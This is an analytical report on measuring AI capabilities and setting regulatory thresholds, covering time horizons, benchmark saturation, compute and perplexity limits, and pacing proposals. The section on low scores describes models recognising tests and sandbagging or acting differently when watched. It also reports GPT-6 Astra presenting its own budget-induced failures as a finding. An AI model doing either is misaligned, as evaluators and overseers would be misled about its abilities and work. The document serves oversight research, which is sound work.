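METR uses more than a hundred tasks, mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They come from two existing collections, HCAST and RE-Bench, and a set of shorter software tasks. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half, so a single slow worker has less influence.) These professionals average about five years of relevant experience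 but know nothing about the project beforehand. METR therefore compares them to new employees or freelancers, and thinks someone who already knows the work would probably need less time.

For each model, METR then fits a curve of this kind:

chance of success = 1/(1 + exp(−b(log₂ H − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, H is the model's 50% time horizon, and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the same curve as in Epoch AI's index, with the logarithm of human time in place of an estimated difficulty. Suppose a model has a horizon of four hours and b is 0.7 (both figures are invented). A one-hour task is two halvings shorter than the horizon, so the exponent is 0.7 × 2, or 1.4, and the chance of success is 80%. A 16-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, and the chance of success is 20%. The model's 80% horizon is therefore about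 one hour, a quarter of its 50% horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a human expert two hours. The agent itself usually works several times faster than people on the tasks it completes. Its chance of success is about even on average across two-hour tasks, but varies widely from one task to another. GPT-5, for example, has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

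This unevenness has led to a dispute about the 80% figures. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalysed the data with a method that lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and concluded that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. METR's figures apply to tasks of typical difficulty for their length, but a user who picks tasks at random will also meet harder ones. Two reasonable analyses of the same data can differ tenfold, so an 80% horizon does not guarantee reliability.

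The most capable models also have horizons too long for METR's task set to measure precisely. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The data included only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and the human times for long tasks were more often guessed than measured. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

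METR (2026) had already reported in March that the results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Correcting one statistical mistake reduced the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on those of older models. The estimates for older models seem more reliable. When METR (2026) enlarged the task set in January and recalculated the horizons of 14 models, most of the new values fell within the old confidence intervals.

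Ho and colleagues compared their scale with METR's and found that it accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Their conversion formula gives GPT-5 a horizon of about three hours, close to METR's own estimate. This is some evidence that both methods track something real, but it is weaker than it looks because both rely heavily on well-defined tasks with answers that a program can check. When Epoch AI launched its index, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon, so a steady rise on the index meant exponential growth in hours. Whether AI seems to advance steadily or explosively therefore depends partly on the scale, which matters for forecasts that extrapolate from either one.

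### When models outgrow the test

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it can no longer distinguish between them. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, became saturated within 14 months of its launch in July 2025. The best score was about 5% at launch, and in September 2026 Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, reported that GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds this to 98% and lists a perfect score on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark. A European standards committee usually takes six years to produce a standard. If one had chosen Tier 4 as its test at the launch, models would have saturated it before the committee was a quarter of the way through its work.

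The index formula shows why high scores are imprecise measures of capability. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, going from 50% to 52% requires a capability gain of about 0.4 points, while going from 97% to 99% requires more than five points, or over four months of progress at the recent rate. On a test of 100 questions, either gain is only two more correct answers, which could easily be luck. Errors in the questions make this worse, because a model that answers a faulty question correctly loses a mark.

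A saturated test still has some use. If lawmakers have set a limit at 50%, a model that scores 98% is clearly over it. But they cannot tell from the test how far the model exceeds the limit, or whether next year's model is even more dangerous.

Designers can replace a saturated test with a harder one, but harder tasks are usually longer and therefore more expensive to run. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that a single run of one of the largest tasks in MirrorCode, a programming benchmark, cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days without human intervention. Running it six times, as METR does with its own tasks, would cost $15,600 for one data point on the curve. A large AI company can easily afford this, but a small regulator probably could not afford to check the company's results on a hundred such tasks.

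### Tests that do not measure what they name

Construct validity is the degree to which a test score supports claims about the thing the test is supposed to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which cannot be measured directly. The same is true of "reasoning" and "safety" in AI models.

Bean and colleagues searched the proceedings of leading AI conferences from 2018 to 2024 and had 29 experts review the 445 benchmarks that met their criteria. Almost all had a weakness in at least one step, from defining the concept to drawing conclusions from the results. About 78% came with a definition of what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. Only 53% came with any evidence that they measured what they were meant to.

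More than a quarter of the benchmarks relied at least partly on material that was readily available, which can mislead in ways that are hard to spot. For example, many AI benchmarks borrow from the AIME, a mathematics competition that does not allow calculators and so uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A high score would therefore not predict how well a language model handles large numbers.

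The review has limits. Pairs of reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately, and the sample covers conference papers but not the private tests that companies and government institutes use to measure dangerous capabilities. Those tests may be better or worse, but they could easily have the same weakness. For example, a benchmark called "biological weapons risk" might consist of multiple-choice questions about microbiology, and a model could answer them all without being able to help anyone troubleshoot a failed experiment.

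Test developers can check for this. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out two conditions from 1950s psychology. Scores on different tests of the same ability should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and they should be distinguishable from scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). AI benchmarks seem less likely to meet the second condition. If a single number predicts most scores, as Ho and colleagues found, then a "biology" test and a "cybersecurity" test may both be measuring general capability. GPT-6 Astra's separate scores for mathematics (170) and software (164) suggest that specific abilities do show up, but the differences are small compared with the gap between generations of models.

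### Scores that are too low

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe an elicitation failure in *We tried to automate Epoch*. They asked GPT-6 Astra to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set the token budget so low that 22% of the runs could not return any answer, and then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

Human testers can make the same mistake. If 22% of runs end without an answer, a model that would get 90% of the tasks right scores only about 70%. A clumsy prompt, a missing tool or a scaffold designed for another company's model can also lower the score, and testers could not tell from the score alone. A developer whose model is close to a limit also benefits from this error, because careful elicitation can only raise the score. Even testers who match a realistic attacker, as the EU Code requires, have only a few weeks, while attackers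 can keep improving their methods for months after release.

A model may score below its ability because it recognises that it is being tested. Tests often have artificial features, such as a company with no history or an unusually well-specified task, and some recent models have written in their reasoning that a situation looked like a test. A model that recognises a test could perform worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, or follow rules that it would break elsewhere. Testers can look for this by reading the model's reasoning, making the tests more realistic, or training the model briefly on similar tasks to see whether its score rises sharply. None of these methods is conclusive, and reading the reasoning is the least conclusive because a model may recognise a test without writing that down. It is unclear how much this recognition distorts capability scores today, but it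 probably matters more for tests of how a model tends to behave than for tests of what it can do.

### Scores that overstate usefulness

Most benchmarks mainly use tasks that are easier to grade than much real work. Epoch AI therefore tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research, analysing data and designing graphics, and graded the results against the standard it applies to employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

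In October 2026, Hong and colleagues reported that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They counted this as failure because a manager would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding, than on work that needed judgement. When Fable 5.1 was asked for a chart in the house style and given plenty of examples, it included so much information that the chart was hard to read.

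In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. None of the six met the employee standard, not even the two at the top of Epoch AI's own index. A leading index value therefore does not indicate that a model can take over this kind of work.

The trial is small, and Epoch AI both wrote the requirements and graded the work. The tasks also come from one research group, so a hospital or a bank might get different results. The trial does not show that AI is unable to do any of this work. Epoch AI had removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and staff now partly automate that task.

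For a regulator, the results are more useful for forecasting economic effects than for judging danger. An employer needs work that is right nearly every time, because checking and repairing it costs money. Someone trying to break into a network may need only one success and can discard the failures, so a model too unreliable to replace an analyst could still help them.

### How many tasks a limit requires

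Any benchmark is a sample from the much larger set of tasks that its designers could have chosen, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different score. If the tasks are independent, the 95% margin of error is roughly

margin = 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n)

where s is the score and n the number of tasks. For a score of 80% on 100 tasks, the square root is √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or 0.04, and the margin is 7.8 percentage points. The model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 88%.

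If the law forbade the release of a model that succeeds on more than 85% of such tasks, a reported score of 80% would not be enough to show that a model complies. A true success rate of 85% is well inside the range consistent with that score. A model with that true rate would score 80% or less about one time in ten, and a developer who could repeat the test with fresh tasks and report only the lowest score would be even more likely to get such a result.

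If the developer must show that the model is below the limit, the whole range has to lie under 85%, which by this formula requires a score of 76% or less. If the regulator must show that the model is above the limit, the score has to be at least 91%. For scores in between, the outcome depends on which of them has the burden of proof, and a law that gives only the figure of 85% does not specify this.

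Adding tasks narrows the range slowly, because halving the margin of error takes four times as many tasks. About 250 tasks would reduce the margin to five points. The developer would need more than 1,300 to show that a model scoring 83% has a true score below 85%.

The tasks must also be independent, and often they are not. If the 100 tasks are really 20 problems in five versions each, and the model always solves either all five versions of a problem or none, the test provides only 20 separate pieces of evidence and the margin grows to 17.5 points. Repeating the same tasks does not solve this problem. Six runs on each of 100 tasks show how consistent the model is on those tasks, but they provide less evidence about its overall success rate than 600 independent tasks would.

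Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. This may not matter much when researchers want to know which of two models is better, but it does when a fine or a release date depends on the result. A margin of error covers only chance variation in the choice of tasks. A poor scaffold or an invalid test can change the score much more, and adding tasks does not correct that error.

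### What a regulator can infer from a score

A high score on a test is good evidence that the model can do the tested tasks under the test conditions, once the tester has ruled out reward hacking and prior exposure to the answers. It is much weaker evidence that the model can do tasks that are longer, messier or dependent on other people's cooperation. If the test measures a dangerous capability, a regulator can still reasonably act on a high score, at least by requiring more realistic tests, because the developer is well placed to show that the danger does not extend to real-world conditions.

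A low score shows that one team, with one scaffold and one budget, did not get the model to succeed. The score is more reassuring if the team tried hard, so the regulator should ask for the scaffold, the budget and a sample of failed runs before accepting it. The regulator should also ask how the failures are distributed across tasks. A model that succeeds on one attempt in five at every task would succeed at least once in ten attempts about 89% of the time. A model with the same average score that always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the others gains nothing from repeated attempts.

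When teams disagree about whether a model has a capability, a success that others can reproduce should count for more than a failure, because a single working method proves that the capability exists. Resolving the dispute between the Fudan and Shanghai researchers over models that copy themselves therefore requires checking whether others can reproduce the reported successes, not just counting the results on each side.

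A missing score is not evidence of low capability. METR listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a time horizon, and attributes such gaps to its limited capacity and its policy of publishing only estimates it can stand behind. Epoch AI gives no general index value to a model with too few usable benchmark results. These gaps are not attempts to hide poor results, but others may be, since a developer that chooses which results to publish will tend to leave out the bad ones. A regulator can remove the advantage of selective reporting by naming the tests in advance and treating an unexplained missing score as a failure to report.

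## Which number should switch an obligation on

Testing a model properly takes weeks and skilled staff, so regulators cannot test every new model. They need a simpler measure to decide which ones to test, and lawmakers have mostly chosen training compute. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold ten times higher, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. President Biden's executive order, since revoked, used the same figure.

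### Counting the operations

Engineers estimate training compute with a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token: one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction, and about four more while the training program works out how to adjust the parameter.

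Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The figure can also be estimated from the hardware. Meta reported using just under 31 million hours of Nvidia H100 time, and each chip has a peak speed of almost 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the chips averaged 35% of that speed, which is plausible for a large training run, they performed between 3.8 and 3.9 × 10²⁵ operations. Llama 3.1 405B is well over the EU threshold but well under the American one. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ FLOP with a model of that size.

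Lawmakers liked this measure partly because developers know in advance whether a model will cross the threshold. They choose N and D before training starts, and the EU AI Act gives them two weeks from the moment they know the model will cross it to notify the Commission. The figure is also hard to dispute. Honest engineers with the same training records will get nearly the same number of operations, whereas honest testers can disagree about whether a model can copy itself. A high threshold spares universities and small firms, which cannot afford training runs of this size.

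Some disputes remain about how to count training compute. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens, and the model has a trillion parameters but uses only 50 billion for each token. Training takes 4.5 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the EU threshold. An outsider who knew only the total number of parameters would estimate 9 × 10²⁵, twenty times the true figure. A developer can also use a large model to write training data for a small one. Under the AI Act's recitals, the compute used to generate such data counts towards the total. California's definition lists later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but does not mention data generation.

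The EU uses the threshold as an initial filter. A developer whose model is above it can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it as a systemic risk. This makes errors in the compute count less serious, as long as officials have some other way to notice a dangerous model that used little compute.

### Why a fixed compute threshold erodes

Such models will become more common because of algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods that gives the same capability for less training compute. Epoch AI estimates it by combining models' capability scores with data on the compute that went into them. If a model matches last year's best score with a sixth of the compute, better methods explain the difference. Ho and colleagues put the gain at about sixfold a year. The compute needed for a fixed level of capability after t years is then

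C(t) = C(0)/6ᵗ

If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, it falls tenfold in ln 10/ln 6, or 1.29 years. A capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP when Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025 would take 10²⁵ in January 2027. The time depends heavily on the rate, ranging from 25 months at a threefold yearly gain to 12 months at a tenfold gain.

One yearly rate may not fit models of every size. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many new methods help large training runs far more than small ones. In an invented example, a method saves only a tenth of the compute at 10²⁰ FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. If methods do scale this way, small developers catch up more slowly than a rate measured on the largest models would suggest, and a threshold stays effective somewhat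 longer for them than for the leading companies.

The 10²⁶ FLOP threshold has become less reliable at identifying the leading companies' models. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates had typically been too high. The American definition therefore does not cover most of the year's models from one of the world's strongest developers. Anthropic may still fall under the state laws if it has trained at least one model above the threshold, which the disclosure does not rule out. But several of California's duties, such as reporting critical incidents, apply to frontier models and not to everything a frontier company makes.

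The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, argued that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone can miss capable models. He said it had kept an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside the rules. Anthropic had called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵. The company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, so the lower threshold would probably bring more of its own models under the rules than of theirs. That makes the recommendation more credible, since companies rarely ask for rules they expect to affect them most.

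A cut to 10²⁵ would offset about 15 months of decline at the sixfold rate. Lawmakers could instead write the decline into the statute, so that the threshold falls by a set factor each year. The threshold would then cover too many models, a problem the chairs of the EU Code raised when they warned that 10²⁵ would soon cover hundreds. Developers keep buying more chips while their methods improve, so the number of models above any fixed threshold grows even as dangerous models start to appear below it. A threshold meant to catch a particular dangerous ability has to fall as that ability takes less compute to achieve, while one meant to catch only the few most advanced models has to rise as the leading developers use more. The existing laws do not specify which purpose their thresholds serve, though the Commission can amend the EU figure, and California's technology department must review the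 state's definitions every year from 2027.

### Compute after pretraining

The formula above describes pretraining. Reinforcement learning takes more compute per token, because the model first has to generate its attempts, at about two operations per parameter for each token, and then be trained on them, at about six. If Meta had put Llama 3.1 405B through a trillion tokens of such attempts, this would have taken roughly 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth of the pretraining compute. Ten times as many tokens would have nearly doubled the model's total training compute.

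Developers have moved in that direction. Epoch AI found that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5, and that compute for this later stage had grown much faster than compute for pretraining. It expected the decline to be temporary, because reinforcement learning would soon take up so much of the compute budget that further growth would raise the total. That may well hold for OpenAI, but Anthropic's totals stayed low in 2026. The forum user backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the company's figure of under 10²⁶ includes reinforcement learning. A commenter replying to the post guesses that the largest Claude models exceeded 10²⁶, which the disclosure does not rule out.

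A legal definition can include reinforcement learning, as California's does, but compute used when people run a model is harder to include. A reasoning model does better when it can write out more intermediate steps or make more attempts, and on many benchmarks a hundredfold increase in this compute raises the score from around 20% to around 80%. The amounts are tiny compared with training. A user who has a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B produce 100 million tokens uses about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of the EU threshold. No plausible change to a training threshold would capture this compute, yet it could determine whether a model succeeds at a break-in. Regulators have to account for it in the test procedure, by requiring testers to use at least as much compute per task as a serious attacker would.

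### Revenue

The American state laws add a second condition, based on revenue. California's SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties, including the published safety framework, for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and New York uses the same sum. Revenue is the easiest of these numbers to check, because accountants already audit it and tax authorities punish misstatements. The threshold also spares companies that could not afford the paperwork.

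A developer's revenue has almost nothing to do with how dangerous its models are. A laboratory with billions from investors and no product to sell would fall below a revenue threshold, while a firm that earned its money from advertising would qualify with its first large model. California also uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so the measure lags behind a company's growth. Because the heaviest duties apply only to developers that meet both the revenue and training compute conditions, they miss companies that have high revenue but train efficiently, as well as those that train on a large scale but earn little. A law that applied when either condition was met would miss fewer developers, but it would also cover large companies that pose no special risk. Spending on AI research might be a better financial measure than revenue, though companies have more freedom in how they classify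 it.

### Capability thresholds in company frameworks

Safety frameworks define their thresholds by the dangerous abilities themselves, so nobody has to guess how compute turns into capability, and a model isn't exempt because it was trained efficiently. But the company learns only after training whether a model has crossed the threshold, and it has to rely on tests and judgement to decide. Anthropic reworded its chemical and biological threshold in 2026, after a new model had arguably met the old one, which shows how much can depend on that judgement.

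A second Anthropic threshold, for AI that speeds up AI research, includes a number. Many researchers fear that such AI could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors with little human involvement. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the policy in force since July 2026 sets two conditions for crossing the threshold. Overall capabilities must be progressing, or Anthropic must expect them to progress, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The automation of research, as opposed to more chips, must also be a plausible cause.

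In the filing for its share offering in early November 2026, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Within days, METR published the result of an investigation for which it had deep access to the company. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times) and attributed most of the speed-up to AI. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, concluded that Anthropic had already met the threshold.

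The estimate is two, with a range from 1.3 to 3, so the evidence doesn't show whether the true figure is above or below two. Anyone applying the rule must also decide when AI began to contribute "much", because a later baseline period has a faster rate and makes the threshold harder to reach. Outsiders can't easily repeat the exercise. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. This threshold is closer to the feared event than any count of operations, but a regulator with ordinary powers could not enforce it.

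### From duties to limits

All the thresholds so far trigger duties to test, report or protect. In the autumn of 2026, the leading companies began to discuss thresholds that would hold back development, a policy they call pacing the frontier. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) defines pacing as intervening to delay when AI of a given capability exists. The aim is to give people time to learn to understand and control the systems before stronger ones arrive.

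Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists the elements that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says a US law should contain at a minimum: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators placed inside companies, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. The speed limit and pacing need a number as much as any reporting duty does, and a mistake in that number would cost far more, because a limit set too low may leave a company's most expensive asset idle.

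### Pachocki's case for perplexity

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached an agreed milestone.

Pachocki argues that the abilities of modern AI come mainly from one simple process, training a model to compress a very large body of data. Compression and prediction are the same task, because a program can store a token in −log₂ p bits if the model gave that token probability p. A token with probability 1/4 takes two bits and a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, so a better predictor makes a smaller file. On this view, the techniques that later make a model good at programming or chemistry mostly draw on what it learned in pretraining, and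 the pretraining loss measures how much it learned.

Loss has advantages over compute as a trigger. It reflects better methods as well as more chips, so efficiency gains do not weaken a loss threshold as they do a compute threshold. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who made this point in favour of perplexity, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency. A developer also knows the loss before reinforcement learning begins and can use it to forecast a model's strength, as Kaplan agrees. Loss also does not saturate as benchmarks do.

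Pachocki published OpenAI's figures on how well 13 models since GPT-3.5 predict code from the company's internal codebase that was not in their training data. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these figures. Loss, or prediction error, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. Suppose the best model has a loss of 0.876 and companies agree to stop at 0.80 (a limit invented for illustration). They would reach it in about three and a half years at the old rate, but in about six months at the new one.

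Part of the acceleration could be an artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord raised this worry and that OpenAI admits there is little held-out data. Another objection is that a model trained on more code will predict code better without being more capable in general. Some evidence from open models counts against this objection, since it makes little difference there whether researchers measure perplexity on code or on web pages.

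Pachocki named four difficulties with the proposal. The companies' loss figures are hard to compare, and they do not correspond to anything a safety evaluator could act on. They also do not reflect progress made after pretraining, and nobody knows the lowest loss that any model could reach.

The comparison problem is partly arithmetic. O’Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, objects that perplexity varies with how a model cuts text into tokens, which is true of raw figures. For example, one model might cut a 1,000-character passage into 250 tokens with an average loss of 1.2, while another cuts it into 200 tokens with an average loss of 1.5. Both have a total loss of 300, or 0.3 per character, so they predict the passage equally well, yet the first looks much better on perplexity, at 3.3 against 4.5. Reporting loss per character removes the difference. The companies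 would still need a common test text that none of them had trained on, which an independent body could assemble and keep secret.

The floor, meaning the lowest loss any model could reach, is harder to estimate. It is above zero because some of any text, such as a phone number that appears for the first time, is unpredictable even to a perfect reader. If the best loss so far is 0.9 and the floor is 0.7, a fall of 0.05 closes a quarter of the remaining gap. If the floor is 0.84, the same fall closes more than four fifths of it. A limit that looked cautious under one assumption could be nearly irrelevant under the other, and no experiment has settled which is right.

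### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan answered on 4 December with Anthropic's loss curve, which goes back to the first Claude model. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that readers can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights, because each company measures loss on its own data. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it for a limit. It leaves out reinforcement learning. A company can shift the figure by changing how it trains the model or formats the evaluation. And a cap would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which may be a more dangerous way to make progress.

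The strongest evidence concerns reinforcement learning. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), from the Japanese news site oaoage, lists the figures Kaplan used for four OpenAI models, along with scores on AECI. AECI is a capabilities index that, like Epoch AI's, puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130.

| Model | Pretraining loss (approximate) | Capabilities index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
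| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but differ by 22 points on Epoch AI's index, about a year and a half of progress at the recent pace. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points lower than o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

OpenAI's graph supports the same conclusion over a longer period. Mowshowitz infers from it that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, except in GPT-4.5. If the companies had agreed in 2023 not to go much below GPT-4's loss, they would have blocked GPT-4.5 but permitted nearly everything else, including the development of reasoning models. Loss has been falling quickly again since GPT-5.3, so a limit set today would restrict development more than a limit set in 2023 would have,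 though how much more would have to be measured.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* examines 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured each base model's loss, adjusted for differences in tokens, and fitted an equation that predicts a model's score on Epoch AI's index from its loss and release date. The equation accounts for 90% of the variation in scores. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the open-weight frontier as a whole. Progress outside pretraining therefore ran at 52% of the overall rate (95% interval 35% to 75%), so a cap on loss could at most halve the pace.

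Ivanov doubts that the result transfers to the closed frontier. The jump from GPT-4o to o3 supports that doubt, since it was a gain of 22 points in about 11 months, more than three times Ivanov's rate. However, that jump included the invention of reasoning models, which cannot happen twice and which came before all of Ivanov's models. Even so, companies under a cap would move their best people and most of their chips to whatever remained legal, so the rate outside pretraining would probably rise. The figure of one half is better read as the most a cap could achieve than as a forecast.

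Kaplan wrote that a complete system would need to mitigate the drawbacks and offered to work on shared measures, so some press accounts go too far in presenting this as a rejection of the proposal. Anthropic wants to follow several measures at once. According to oaoage, these are overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, and the company plans to share data with OpenAI and others. These measures fit the danger better than loss does, but they are less precise, and METR's redacted report shows how hard it is to establish how much AI is speeding up AI research. Both companies also have interests at stake. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) notes that Anthropic's charts end with three unreleased models, and that the latest, from November, has a much lower loss than its predecessors. A limit near the level of today's released models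 would therefore already affect Anthropic.

### Gaming and unused progress

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts advanced AI and favours slowing it down, examined a simple version of the proposal in which companies train no model with a lower perplexity for some months. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, judged that this would help, but less than other methods of pacing.

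A company could cheat a perplexity limit by making its model look worse than it is. This reverses the incentive under most benchmarks, which is to make a model look better. One example in the paper is a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives every Z a probability of zero, and because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, its perplexity is infinite, even though it could be extremely capable. Auditors would spot that trick, but there are subtler methods. A company could train on data that worsen the score in ways that are hard to reverse, or replace next-token prediction with another objective, and honest experts might disagree about whether that was cheating. Auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to reveal hidden capabilities.

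Larsen and colleagues also worry about unused progress, which they call an overhang. A cap on finished models does not stop research into better methods, and companies would have every reason to continue it. If methods improved sixfold during a one-year cap, the first training run afterwards could use the whole gain, and anyone who stole the methods could use it sooner. Larsen and colleagues point out that almost every plan for slowing AI creates an overhang. They do not think this defeats the proposal, because an overhang does net harm only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the extra time gained before, and governments might lift the limit gradually or never.

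Only one of Pachocki's four difficulties, the neglect of later training, worries Larsen and colleagues much. They find it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human. Such a system could probably build smarter ones without exceeding the limit. They consider the other difficulties manageable, partly because they are convinced that AI should slow down now, so the exact level of the limit matters little to them. The second and fourth difficulties deserve more weight from readers who don't share that conviction, because both concern when a limit is justified at all. Larsen and colleagues also note that Pachocki names nobody to decide whether a company has exceeded the limit.

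### Limiting the compute spent on research

The same group prefers to restrict what goes into research. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would cap the share of a company's computing power that it may spend on making AI more capable. In their illustration, an unrestricted company spends 64% on capabilities research and 19% on serving customers. Under a cap, those shares might be 20% and 51%. Because researchers need chips to try out ideas, the cap would slow the discovery of new methods as well as their use, so fewer unused methods would build up. Unused computing capacity would build up instead, since the company could switch its chips back to research the day the cap ended.

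A company would log every job with its user, chips, time and data. It would convert different chips into a common unit, sort the jobs into categories and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects it had classed as harmless. An outside auditor would check the result. Lifland argues that nearly every kind of pacing needs such records, including kinds that don't mention compute, because the obvious way to evade any restriction on research is to do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published by Anthropic, already gives a snapshot of the company's own compute allocation.

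Capping only the share of compute used for research is an incomplete limit. Cutting that share from 64% to 20% reduces research compute by a factor of 3.2. If the company's total capacity doubles every year, its research compute returns to its old level after 20 months, with the cap still in force. A lasting limit would have to fix an absolute amount or lower the share as the company grows.

It also needs a definition of capabilities research that companies can't evade by disputing what counts. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) sets three conditions for such a definition. First, restricting the listed activities must slow AI progress substantially. Second, the restriction must still do so when companies rename or rearrange their work to escape it. Third, reasonable experts must mostly agree on how to classify a given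 job, even where they disagree about how useful it is.

A rule that counted everything a company does would meet all three conditions. Westover and Sheffield reject it because they want companies to put the remaining compute into safety, and because outside access to models spreads power and knowledge of what the models can do. They therefore exempt some kinds of work but count doubtful cases, because they think counting a harmless project does little damage, whereas exempting a useful one would defeat the rule's purpose. They also ignore activities that use little compute. If the definition proves too hard to apply, they would drop the exemptions for narrow safety work and narrow product development.

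Dean and Larsen's version of capabilities compute covers experimenting on algorithms and data, generating and filtering data, training more capable models, and using AI internally for any of these. Work that helps both safety and capabilities counts in full. Suppose a team trains a model to find hidden flaws in code that other models write. The detector is a safety tool, but the company could also use it to score attempts in reinforcement learning and so produce a model that programs better. The project would count toward the cap, although it is the kind of research that a pause is supposed to make room for. This seems a real drawback of the strict approach, but a looser one would let companies describe most of their research as safety work.

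Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method would not work against companies determined to cheat, for example by using outside compute or misclassifying research. They think further audit measures could keep the error around 6%.

### The case against any limit

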